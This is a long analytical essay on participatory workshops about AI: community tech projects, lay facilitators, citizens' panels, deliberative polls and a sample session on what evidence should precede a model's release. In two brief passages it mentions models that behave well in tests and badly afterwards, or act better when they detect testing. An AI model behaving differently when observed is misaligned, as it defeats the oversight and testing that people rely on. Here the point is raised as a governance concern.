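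*Content Analysis of a Rural Community's Interaction with its Cultural Heritage* reports that the display in Wray, a village of about 500 residents, had collected 2,639 photos by February 2015, more than eight years after the first screen went up. A local technology enthusiast organised meetings and helped the researchers install the equipment. Any resident could start a category, such as old photos or the 1967 flood, but then had to approve every picture in it. The villagers had taken over the content, while the researchers were still developing the software. Wray is good evidence that residents will look after something they care about for years, but it doesn't show that they could have kept the display running without the researchers.

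The voting device went to people who already felt that researchers kept studying them and left little behind. *Strategies for Engaging Communities in Creating Physical Civic Technologies* (Taylor, Clarke and colleagues, 2018) restates the general lesson of the two projects, which is that residents find it hard to maintain or change a prototype once the researchers have gone.

Their next project, in the Ardler neighbourhood of Dundee, therefore tried to pass on skills as well as devices. About a dozen people, half of them residents, came regularly to three six-hour events. Residents began as the experts, showing the visiting technology enthusiasts round the neighbourhood, and nobody touched electronics until the second event. Participants later built devices from kits and largely decided where to put them. The researchers had still chosen the subject, technology for public spaces.

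*Insights Into Legacy* (Thorn, Spence and colleagues, 2024) describes a project in which the community side chose the subject and held the money. Nenescape, a temporary heritage partnership in Northamptonshire, had won £2.6 million in lottery funding. It paid the University of Nottingham £31,000 under three grants for an app that shows local history when walkers scan decorated signs along a disused railway. The university added £14,000 and some staff time.

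Over six years this grew into five projects with 23 partners. Two of the projects, a poetry trail and a giant boot sculpture, went ahead without the researchers' direct involvement. But when the lottery money ended in 2022, only Nenescape's core team knew how to edit the app's content. The team wrote a guide and trained its partners, but nobody volunteered to take over the editing. The partners were short of money, editing was not part of anyone's job, and the Nenescape officer who had championed the project from the start was leaving. Thorn and colleagues call this a critical weakness, even though the organisations had formally arranged everything.

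They also conclude that researchers should consider giving communities a large part of a project's funding, with few conditions. The experience of Nenescape, which set the goals and judged the results itself, supports this. But Nenescape was a publicly funded body with staff, which makes it very different from a group of residents, and it had this control only while its grant lasted.

Regular pay makes it easier to find people for the routine work, but somebody has to keep raising the money. Kotturi, Hui and colleagues (2024), in *Sustaining Community-Based Research in Computing*, compare two programmes that help small businesses with technology:

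| | Tech Help Desk, Pittsburgh | Community Tech Workers, Detroit |
|---|---|---|
| Started | 2019 | 2022 |
| Who gives the help | volunteers, nearly all from Carnegie Mellon University | mostly paid local people, who help train newcomers |
| Running cost | $200 a month and about 34 hours of volunteers' time | about $350,000 a year |
| People helped | dozens of business owners | at least 160 businesses |

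The Pittsburgh and Detroit projects were both still running when Kotturi and colleagues wrote, but neither had become independent of its university. The Pittsburgh community centre wanted one of its own staff to manage the help desk but would have needed money to fund this. Its director said the service relied on "a steady supply of labor or money". In Detroit, the organisers had planned part-time jobs, but they offered full-time work after finding that recruits were already juggling shifts in factories and fast-food restaurants. Local funders had promised roughly a third of the next year's cost.

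The Pittsburgh organisers planned for volunteers to leave. Those about to graduate gave months of notice, and the business owner met the old and new volunteers together. In Detroit, local staff had an advantage because some clients knew the staff's parents, and the university's students learned to let the staff lead. Clients still missed appointments, so having a local person in charge did not solve Munarini's attendance problem.

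Kotturi and colleagues helped run these programmes, and two of the co-authors work for the community organisations. They know things an outsider wouldn't, but they also have an interest in the programmes' reputation. Comparing two programmes that survived also can't show why they did, since programmes that collapsed may have done many of the same things.

### Lay leaders, peers and software

Swedish study circles, small groups of adults who learn about a subject together, have relied on lay leaders for more than a century. According to training material for new leaders from the workers' educational association ABF (2025), participants and leaders have equal rights to influence the content and the way of working. This goes further than Munarini's handover because participants can influence the question as well as the activities.

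Participants in study circles also have time to use that right. Folkuniversitetet, another Swedish education association, says a state-subsidised circle must last at least nine study hours of 45 minutes each, over three or more sessions. That minimum of six and three-quarter hours is more than three times the length of Munarini's plan. A group that dislikes the first session's question can change it in the second.

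Giving participants equal rights doesn't guarantee that they will converse as equals. In *Samordningsproblem i studiecirkelsamtal*, Lundberg analysed talk in one study circle and found that participants sometimes coordinated their turns badly, in ways that bear on equality and respect. The researchers interviewed for Universitetsläraren's *Let research be a group learning experience* (2026) advise circle leaders to listen and ask questions rather than lecture. A leader with no expertise may find this easier than a researcher does, because the leader has less specialist knowledge to explain.

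Health courses offer a more direct comparison. In 1986 Kate Lorig and colleagues at Stanford randomly assigned 100 people to an arthritis course taught by lay people, one taught by professionals, or no course. Those with professional teachers learned more facts, while those with lay teachers made more progress with relaxation exercises. A 2007 Cochrane review of 17 trials found that lay-led courses for people with long-term illnesses brought small, short-term improvements in confidence and self-rated health. The lay leaders in Lorig's later courses had several days of training and followed a detailed manual, so they could teach the course well but had little freedom to change its content.

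People may also be more candid with a peer. In a 1999 experiment in Canada by Carrie Clark and colleagues, 120 users of mental health services rated those services in interviews with either a staff member or a fellow client. Average satisfaction was similar, but people gave more extremely negative answers to fellow clients. A job applicant might likewise criticise Munarini's definition more freely in front of another applicant than in front of Munarini. However, the interviews in the experiment were private, and in a group, people may be especially reluctant to mention a disability or dismissal in front of a peer from the same town.

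Software can do parts of the facilitator's job. Stanford's online deliberation platform, which Meta's forums used, keeps a queue of speakers, limits their time and prompts quiet participants. Lodewijk Gelauff and colleagues reported in 2023 that participants rated its discussions about as highly as those with human moderators. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a language model that turned people's written opinions into a group statement, then revised it in response to their criticisms. Participants preferred the model's statement to a human mediator's 56 per cent of the time. However, the mediators were other participants rather than skilled facilitators, and the group members never spoke to one another.

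Today's models are much stronger and could probably do more of a facilitator's work. They would suit an organiser who has many groups and few helpers. But people who worry that software is profiling them may not want software to run the meeting, and a model made by an AI company would be summarising criticism of the AI industry. Someone would still have to choose the question and write the model's instructions, and that person would have much of the authority that Munarini wants to share.

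### Relying on one volunteer

The co-facilitator is a selected case. Even if only one participant in ten would offer to help, about a third of four-person sessions would include someone who would, and organisers have less to report when nobody offers. This selection matters little for running one more session, which takes only one willing person, typical or not. It matters more for the claim about authority, because someone keen enough to volunteer probably agrees with the researcher more than the other participants do.

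Whether participants can take over also affects how long the workshops can continue. Suppose a trained volunteer has a 70 per cent chance of still being available a year later. One volunteer then has a 34 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) of still being available after three years. With two volunteers who leave independently of each other, the chance that at least one remains is 57 per cent. If whoever remains trains a replacement at the end of each year, the workshops lose their leaders only if both leave in the same year, which has a 9 per cent chance of happening each year. The chance of lasting three years then rises to 75 per cent. The second volunteer contributes slightly more of the gain over a single volunteer than the replacements do.

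Co-facilitation can also be free labour. Munarini gained material for a thesis and a publication, while the co-facilitator received no money and the paper doesn't name them. She could reply that the person offered, may have wanted to stay anonymous, and learned something useful, and that she had no budget to pay anyone. That is a fair defence for a single afternoon, but it is less convincing as a model for other organisers, because people who can afford to volunteer repeatedly tend to have another income. The Pittsburgh volunteers could give two or three hours a week because the university was already supporting them. Jefferson East, the Detroit organisation, insisted on paying local people partly because it wanted them to gain work experience that could lead to better jobs.

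I find the worry about framing more serious. The co-facilitator had learned what the workshop was about from Munarini, in a session that opened with her talk. Munarini praises the co-facilitator's familiarity with the activities, but that familiarity would also pass Munarini's assumptions on to the next group. Every new facilitator may start from somebody's model, and a former participant may know which parts were confusing or irrelevant, but that knowledge changes the workshop only if the co-facilitator is free to act on it. Munarini could have asked the co-facilitator to change at least one thing in the third session, and recorded the change and the reason for it.

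Some groups set their own agenda. Queer in AI, a grassroots organisation of queer people in the field, runs its own workshops and social events, and has developed its initiatives through its members' participation. But *Queer In AI* (2023) warns that hierarchy, poor accessibility and funding can undermine that participation. Participants who take over from a researcher can also end up dominating the group.

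### Training, pay and materials for AI topics

A new facilitator needs instructions, which can take longer to write than an organiser might expect. While preparing his Women's Institute session, Davies began writing a separate guide for each activity, hoping others could combine them into new agendas. He soon realised he couldn't produce good reusable guides in the time he had, even though he had designed the activities himself.

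Part of the difficulty was that the facilitator relied on his own knowledge and skills. When a participant chose a picture of AI, he used his knowledge of the set to add other issues it might raise. For his demonstration, he asked a laptop aloud for a short history of AI, and an AI agent wrote one and sent it to a receipt printer that he had reverse-engineered. Few volunteers could repeat that from a page of instructions. Printing the picture cards, more than 30 large colour sheets, would also be expensive for a small group.

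A guide can also pass its writer's bias on to new facilitators. Davies described each possible future by starting with the fear and ending with the hope, to avoid leaving people frightened, but one participant felt that this made AI look too good. Anyone who followed the same script would probably get the same effect. Davies now suggests showing quotations from named people on different sides of each debate. It would also help if the guide explained the purpose of each activity and marked what a new facilitator may change. Lorig's manual made lay teachers reliable by prescribing the content, but a workshop guide has to leave some of the content open if participants are to take over the question.

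Materials about AI go out of date quickly. The Pittsburgh programme checks its online resources every year, including a page of ChatGPT prompts, because the screens in its how-to videos soon stop matching the real ones. Organisers of AI workshops could put current examples on a separate, dated page and check it before each session. An exercise where people write down their own experiences of applying for jobs needs much less updating. The guide should also be a file that the next facilitator can edit. A company gave a Detroit restaurant a free website but never showed the owners how to change the opening hours or the menu, and the programme's staff decided it was easier to build a new one.

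The volunteer could train over several sessions, leading one activity in the first, then a whole session while the researcher watches, and then one without the researcher. They would need practice in keeping personal stories confidential, especially if they know some of the participants, and a way to deal with technical questions, such as writing them down for a practitioner to answer later. A participant in one Swedish study circle valued being able to show "that you do not have all the answers", and a facilitator should be able to do the same.

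Paying two co-facilitators would cost far less than the Detroit programme. If each spends eight hours in training and six hours on each of four workshops, including preparation, they work 64 hours in total, which costs €1,280 at €20 an hour. This is more than Munarini had, but a small addition to a research grant if the researcher asks for it at the start.

Before the first of these sessions, the researcher and the co-facilitators should agree in writing who keeps the notes, who controls the budget and who can change the question. Thorn and colleagues found that a written plan helped everyone at Nenescape know what to expect, although it could not ensure that anyone was willing to be editor. The agreement should also let the participants end the sessions. Kotturi and colleagues question whether every programme ought to last, and a group that has said what it wanted to say about hiring software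 may have no reason to meet again.

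## Whether people without technical training can judge questions of AI governance

A former participant can run a workshop on hiring software because nearly every adult has applied for a job. Participants in a workshop on AI safety would have less experience to draw on. UTOPIA's graphic workers could not have programmed a page-layout system, but they had laid out pages for years and could tell from a cardboard mock-up when a design would get in their way. Hardly anyone has comparable experience of how frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, fail. Many users have caught a chatbot inventing a fact, but few have seen a model behave well in tests and badly afterwards, or help a stranger make a poison. The worst failures may have no precedent, in which case no recruitment method could find someone who has experienced one.

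A sceptic would therefore expect a safety workshop to collect guesses based on films, headlines and whatever the organiser said at the start. Passing those guesses to a regulator could do harm if they drew attention away from dangers that specialists understand and towards ones that are easy to picture.

### Participatory design and systems that change

Researchers in the Scandinavian tradition raised a version of this doubt before chatbots were common. Bratteteig and Verne (2018), in *Does AI make PD obsolete?*, concluded that the classic methods of participatory design still help with parts of the process. But they thought AI brought new difficulties, all of which arise because the technology changes unpredictably over time. Hossain and Ahmed (2021), in *Towards a New Participatory Approach for Designing Artificial Intelligence and Data-Driven Technologies*, set out three of them:

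- Designers cannot foresee everything a trained system will do, so they struggle to explain it to participants.
- Participants cannot judge a design during the project, because its effects appear only after long use.
- Some systems learn while people use them, so users have to watch what they are teaching the system.

A cardboard laser printer was a good stand-in for a real one because everybody knew what a printer would do. Nobody can build a similar model of a system whose makers cannot predict its behaviour, so Bratteteig and Verne suggested discussing possible futures instead.

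Hossain and Ahmed think the difficulties are smaller than this. They point out that some machine learning is easy to explain, such as a method that classifies a new case by finding the most similar old ones. That is a fair reply for a simple hiring tool, which might reject an applicant for resembling people the company turned down before. It doesn't help with frontier models, which are very large neural networks, and Hossain and Ahmed agree that those are hard to explain. For the problem of time, they propose lasting alliances between participants and managers, which would let participants object to later changes. They had not yet tested the idea, and it depends on finding managers who want such an alliance. They also describe Bratteteig and Verne as arguing that AI makes participatory design obsolete, which overstates Bratteteig and Verne's conclusion.

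Elmqvist and colleagues concede that no community project can realistically take part in training a foundation model, the general model underneath many products, because training can cost over a billion dollars. They see more opportunity for participation in the systems that organisations build on top of these models, where people who know a trade or a place can influence the data and how the system fits their work. Munarini's invented hiring tool would be one of these systems. But a safety workshop would mostly be about the foundation model, since a dangerous ability in it can appear in any product that uses it.

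*Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism* (2024) calls Bratteteig and Verne's proposals "not sufficiently political" and proposes instead that people decide together who will be accountable for an AI system before anyone builds or releases it. Participants would then design the rules around the system and could leave its internal workings to others. They would need less technical knowledge for this, but still enough to write rules that people can follow.

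### Experience, acceptable risk and feasibility

How much knowledge people need depends on what an organiser asks them. Questions about AI governance combine at least three things:

| | In hiring | For a frontier model | Who is best placed to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What has happened to people | Did a timed video interview shut out someone who stammers? | Did a chatbot's advice lead someone to harm themselves? | the people it happened to |
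| What risks are acceptable, and who should decide | How many good applicants may a tool wrongly reject to save recruiters' time? | How sure must a company be before it releases a model? | everyone who would bear the risk or share the benefit |
| What is technically feasible | Can an auditor find bias without seeing the training data? | Can a test expose a model that behaves differently when it is being tested? | specialists |

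A little algebra shows why specialists have no special authority over acceptable risk. Let *p* be the chance that releasing a model leads to a serious accident, *B* the benefit if it doesn't, and *L* the loss if it does. Releasing the model is worthwhile on balance if (1 − *p*)*B* is greater than *pL*, which is the same as

*p* < *B* / (*B* + *L*)

Someone who thinks the accident would be nine times as bad as the benefit is good should accept a risk of up to 10 per cent, while someone who thinks it would be 999 times as bad should accept no more than 0.1 per cent. These two people can agree completely about the technology and still disagree about the release. A computer scientist may know more about *p*, but no one learns from a computer science degree how bad a given loss would be. The formula also assumes that the same people get the benefit and bear the loss. When a company's customers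 get the benefit and strangers bear the loss, deciding whose view counts is a political question.

Specialists also disagree about *p*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent, so some researchers must have given figures far above the median. A panel of non-experts can say how cautious a government should be while specialists disagree, even though it cannot settle the disagreement itself.

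Lay participants often raise questions about values unprompted. The People's Panel on AI, a randomly selected group that followed the fringe events around Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit, could ask about anything it had heard. According to Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 3* (2023), its priority questions were about where AI fits into the kind of life people value.

Most real disputes about AI governance involve both values and facts. Belgium held a citizens' panel on AI in 2024, and many of its members knew nothing about the subject beforehand. The Belgian FPS Foreign Affairs, the ministry in charge, reports that the panel wanted the EU's AI Act to give a higher risk level to deepfakes, which are convincing fake videos of real people. That judgement depends partly on how much it matters if citizens can no longer trust what they see, which the panel was as qualified as anyone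 to decide. It also depends on how often deepfakes deceive people, and the panel needed evidence to judge that.

Feasibility also limits which answers about acceptable risk make sense. If a group demands proof that a model will never cause harm, and no company can supply it, the group has in effect voted for a ban. Supporting a ban is legitimate, but the group's members should know that they are doing so.

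### A safety question as a two-hour task

If an organiser simply asks four strangers what evidence a company must show before releasing a model it cannot fully test, the strangers will probably say nothing or express a general wish for more testing. The question becomes manageable if specialists prepare the technical part in advance and the participants decide what evidence would satisfy them.

The one technical idea participants need is why a company can't test everything. If a model's true failure rate is *q*, its chance of passing *n* tests in a row is (1 − *q*)^*n*. That chance is 5 per cent when *q* is about 3/*n*, so at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, a model that passes every test could still have a failure rate that high. After passing 10,000 tests, it might still fail up to three times in 10,000 requests, or 300 times a day if users make a million similar requests daily.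 This estimate assumes that the tests resemble what users will do, but some users will try things that no tester thought of. The facilitator can leave out the formula and explain that passing every test limits the risk but doesn't remove it.

The organiser could then invent a company, as Munarini did. This company wants to release an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, for three uses: arranging a calendar, paying household bills, and answering anyone's questions about chemistry. The calendar use can do little damage, while the bill-paying use can cost users money. The chemistry use could hurt people who have never used the model, if someone asks it how to make a weapon.

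Some evidence suggests that non-experts can judge which uses of AI need stronger safeguards. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a November 2025 forum where 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents. They favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones, but became more open to these if the agent had safeguards, such as asking for the user's approval before completing an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that participants consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. Meta was one of six companies involved, and user approval is a safeguard that companies can easily accept. The choice of options may therefore have helped produce the result.

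The two hours might go as follows:

| Minutes | Task |
|---|---|
| 10 | Each person writes about something they rely on but can't check, such as a medicine or a lift, and why they trust it |
| 15 | The facilitator explains what tests can show, then reads out two short statements, one for early release and one for waiting |
| 10 | The group asks questions, and the facilitator notes any that need a specialist |
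| 15 | Working alone, each person chooses evidence cards for each of the three uses |
| 25 | The group compares its choices and discusses the differences |
| 10 | Break |
| 20 | The group discusses who should check the evidence and who can stop a release |
| 15 | Each person writes a rule for one use |

The evidence cards would include the company's own test results, results from testers the company doesn't pay, a trial with a few hundred users, a proven way to withdraw the model, and a named person who is accountable for any harm. A specialist would write on the back of each card what that evidence costs and what it cannot show. One card should read "No evidence would be enough."

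Participants could write the rule by completing the sentence "Before releasing a model for this use, the company must show ... to ..., who can ...". For the chemistry model, someone might write that the company must show independent test results to a regulator, who can forbid the release. A civil servant could use that answer. Participants could not specify how many tests to run or how to design them, and they shouldn't try to.

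Comparisons with familiar products can mislead, though. Unlike a lift under inspection, a model might behave better if it can detect that it is being tested. The facilitator has to explain where the comparison fails, and participants have to take that explanation on trust, so the plan reduces but does not end their dependence on specialists.

### The indicators from Munarini's workshops

Munarini's participants did something similar when they wrote indicators for ARIA, her invented hiring tool. Two of Munarini's four examples are the requests for different interview formats and for an explanation of how games assess applicants. The third is for hiring managers to prepare questions that "show applicants that the company really cares about diversity", and the fourth is for recruiters to learn more about a job so that they can screen applicants with better keywords.

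Several of these are more about good hiring than about AI. A firm that reads every application by hand could still offer different interview formats and ask about diversity. Keyword searches and online games involve software, but not necessarily AI. None of the four addresses whether ARIA rejects more women than men, although that was the fault in the Amazon system that Munarini modelled it on.

One would expect this from people who answer from experience, since they have sat through interviews but have never seen a hiring tool's error rates. Applicants also have good reason to care about the whole process, because a fair algorithm does little to help someone who then faces an unfair interview.

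The gap matters, however, for an audit of an AI system. A company could meet the diversity indicator while its software discarded every application with a foreign name. Only the applicants the software let through would be asked the reassuring questions.

A specialist can turn some of the indicators into tests. To test the one about interview formats, an auditor could have the same people answer the same questions on video and in writing, then check whether the tool scores them differently. The auditor might never have thought of this test without the applicants, who couldn't have run it themselves. It is harder to see how an auditor could measure a company's wish to seem to care.

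The exercise may have led people to focus on hiring practice. Munarini's format, a person and the action they should take, encourages advice to recruiters. A prompt such as "The tool must never ..." might have produced more answers about the tool. Munarini also gives only four examples, chosen to illustrate the exercise, so the other indicators may have more to do with AI.

### What ten minutes of teaching can do

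An introductory talk can influence a group even more than the wording of an exercise. At the Women's Institute in Randwick, after his pictures, quiz and demonstration, Davies spent about five minutes describing five possible futures, including a burst financial bubble, a revolution in health and education, and a crisis of lost jobs and skills. The 31 participants then sat at six tables, where each group spent fifteen minutes discussing the near future of one subject, such as work or the environment.

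The quiz showed how little some participants had followed the subject. Most of those who guessed when ChatGPT came out chose 2015 or earlier, but it was released in November 2022. Yet during the demonstration they asked whether the software would recognise that "WI" stood for Women's Institute and how much its answer depended on the wording of the request, which are both good questions about how a language model works. The 15 messages they handed in at the end included questions, ideas and requests for policy.

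The complaints that the hour favoured AI concerned the account of the five futures, which had hopeful endings, and the table discussions, for which Davies had asked for "incremental progress" to keep people away from both paradise and disaster. But asking for progress presupposes that AI will be part of it, which leaves little room for people who would prefer to reject AI.

Munarini's ten-minute talk, mostly about hype and bias, leaned the other way. "Question Zero" did give people explicit permission to reject AI, which some of the Randwick group felt they lacked. But people who are given a tool based on Amazon's just after hearing about discriminatory job advertisements will probably look for discrimination. If the two organisers had swapped audiences, each would probably have taken different notes.

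Both tried to be balanced, and neither asked people for their views before and after, so nobody can say how far either talk moved them. Kestin and Soares did ask, at a public event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is co-author of a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed the argument for 35 with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who raised objections, and took questions for another 13. Before and after, people chose a range for the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similar if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Of about 180 people in the room, 89 answered both surveys. Kestin and Soares sorted them by how much they already knew:

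| Knew the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| moderately | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| a great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| as an expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

All these groups started from similar estimates. People who knew a little also gained the most confidence, 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. Kestin and Soares take this rise as a sign that people had updated their beliefs and saw the matter more clearly. But a persuasive talk would raise confidence whether or not its claims were right, and the survey did not test what anyone had learned.

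The audience had chosen to attend an event with an alarming title, there was no comparison group, and the speaker was one of the paper's two authors. The ten "experts" were self-described, and only two of them changed their answer. Even so, the pattern is a reason for caution when running workshops for non-experts, since an hour of one speaker's arguments moved them most.

### What people learn in a weekend

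If an hour can move opinions, longer events have to show that people also learn something. The most detailed figures come from a deliberative poll that Stanford ran with Meta in October 2023. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, report on 1,545 participants in four countries, who deliberated over a weekend. The table gives the percentage who answered correctly before and after:

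| | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it means when a chatbot "hallucinates" (makes things up) | 25 → 33 | 40 → 60 | 29 → 46 | 34 → 50 |
| What data language models learn from | 23 → 27 | 28 → 41 | 13 → 21 | 20 → 24 |
| How AI chatbots work | 38 → 37 | 44 → 49 | 41 → 47 | 30 → 37 |

Participants learned, but not a great deal. After a whole weekend, fewer than half of them in every country could identify the correct definition of how a chatbot works. Only participants were tested, so some of the gain may come from seeing the same questions twice. But the gains came with fewer "don't know" answers, which suggests people were filling gaps in their knowledge more than correcting mistakes.

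The share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact also rose, by 4 to 9 percentage points in each country. Chang and colleagues compared changes in participants' views of specific proposals with changes among 1,108 people who only filled in the surveys. This is better than no comparison, but the participants were probably keener, since only 39 per cent of those invited to the event took part, against 74 per cent of the comparison group. In Germany, the two groups disagreed on 13 of 36 proposals before the event began.

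Low scores may matter less than they seem to. The participants were deciding questions such as whether a chatbot should disclose that it is a chatbot, and people can have a sensible view of that without knowing what data a model learned from. But they would need to know what a test can show to answer the question about releasing an untestable model.

Belgium gave its 60 panellists far more time, three weekends between February and April 2024. *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), from the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union, compares their average answers before and after, on a scale from 1 to 5. Trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8, worry about its development fell from 3.5 to 2.8, and agreement that it threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5. Interest in the subject hardly changed. These are large shifts, but there was no comparison group,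 and all the questions were about attitudes, so the results do not show how much the panellists learned.

Petit and Oleart (2026), in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, offer a less flattering explanation. They observed the panel and report that the organisers gave no initial briefing, that the first speakers were mostly positive about AI, and that none of the more than 40 experts came from trade unions or digital rights groups. A suggested reading list included books by the president of Microsoft and the head of its AI division. When the panellists were more critical than expected, the organisers changed the speakers for the last weekend to "re-balance" the discussion. Petit and Oleart are critics of such panels in general and did not measure attitudes themselves, but the change of speakers is a good reason not to attribute the rise in trust to learning.

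However, the panel did not simply adopt its speakers' outlook. In its report, the panel warned of rising unemployment and a threat to many professions, which is hard to reconcile with an average score of 1.5 for the statement that AI threatens employment. Perhaps the panellists thought good policy could prevent these losses. The questionnaire, which came at the end of a friendly weekend, may also have measured their mood as much as their judgement.

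The People's Panel had much less time. HVM, the firm that led its discussions, announced 12 members in *Bringing people together on a topic that affects us all* (2023), and 11 took part. In Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 4* (2023), the organisers say that members could offer informed views after about six hours of discussion. This is plausible, since the members had tried out AI tools and talked to scientists, but it is the organisers' impression and not a measurement.

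More recent polls have dealt more directly with regulation. In October 2025, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's law on AI systems that make decisions about people. The comparison groups had 273 and 67 members. The topics included AI at work, so this poll is the closest of them to Munarini's subject. With only 52 people, any percentage for Colorado is uncertain by up to about 14 points either way.

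*Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) reports that at a December 2024 workshop held by vTaiwan, a Taiwanese public consultation project, 53.1 per cent of participants changed their position on whether AI companies should disclose their algorithms and data. Some people give different answers when asked the same question twice, so a changed position does not prove that someone has learned anything.

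At Harvard, participants became more afraid of AI, while those in Belgium and in Meta's poll became more favourable to it. One explanation is that people move towards the outlook of whoever is speaking. Another is that the events covered different things, and that practical uses reassure people while arguments about extinction alarm them, perhaps rightly in both cases. Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* page describes an experiment by Sveinung Arnesen and colleagues that supports the second explanation. The experiment had a comparison group, and participants became more supportive of AI in decision-making once they knew more about specific uses, though someone had to choose which uses to describe.

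### What two hours could achieve

Two hours is long enough to change what people say about AI, since one hour did so at Harvard. It is probably too short to give them a general understanding of the technology, because even a weekend of teaching did not do that. If people learned at a steady rate over a ten-hour weekend, a two-hour workshop would produce a fifth of the gain, so even the best result in Meta's poll, about 20 points in Germany, would shrink to about 4. People may well learn more in the first hours than in later ones, but Munarini's plan left only ten minutes for a talk. In a group of four, even a 20-point gain would mean less than one extra person with the right answer, so no quiz could detect it.

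An organiser with two hours should therefore teach only what the question requires. People need no teaching to describe their own rejection. To judge what evidence should precede a release, they need the one idea about tests and a fair account of the options. The organiser should ask a specialist whether a particular test works, because two hours with non-experts would be wasted on that question.

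Participants can also notice when a question is beyond them. In Belgium, some panellists said they didn't know enough about the economic effects of AI to reach a finished position, and one who agreed with a text abstained from the vote on it because he felt unable to take much part in the debate. Every group is asked for actions in both Munarini's format and the rule-writing exercise above, so both need a space on the sheet where people can write what they would need to know before answering.
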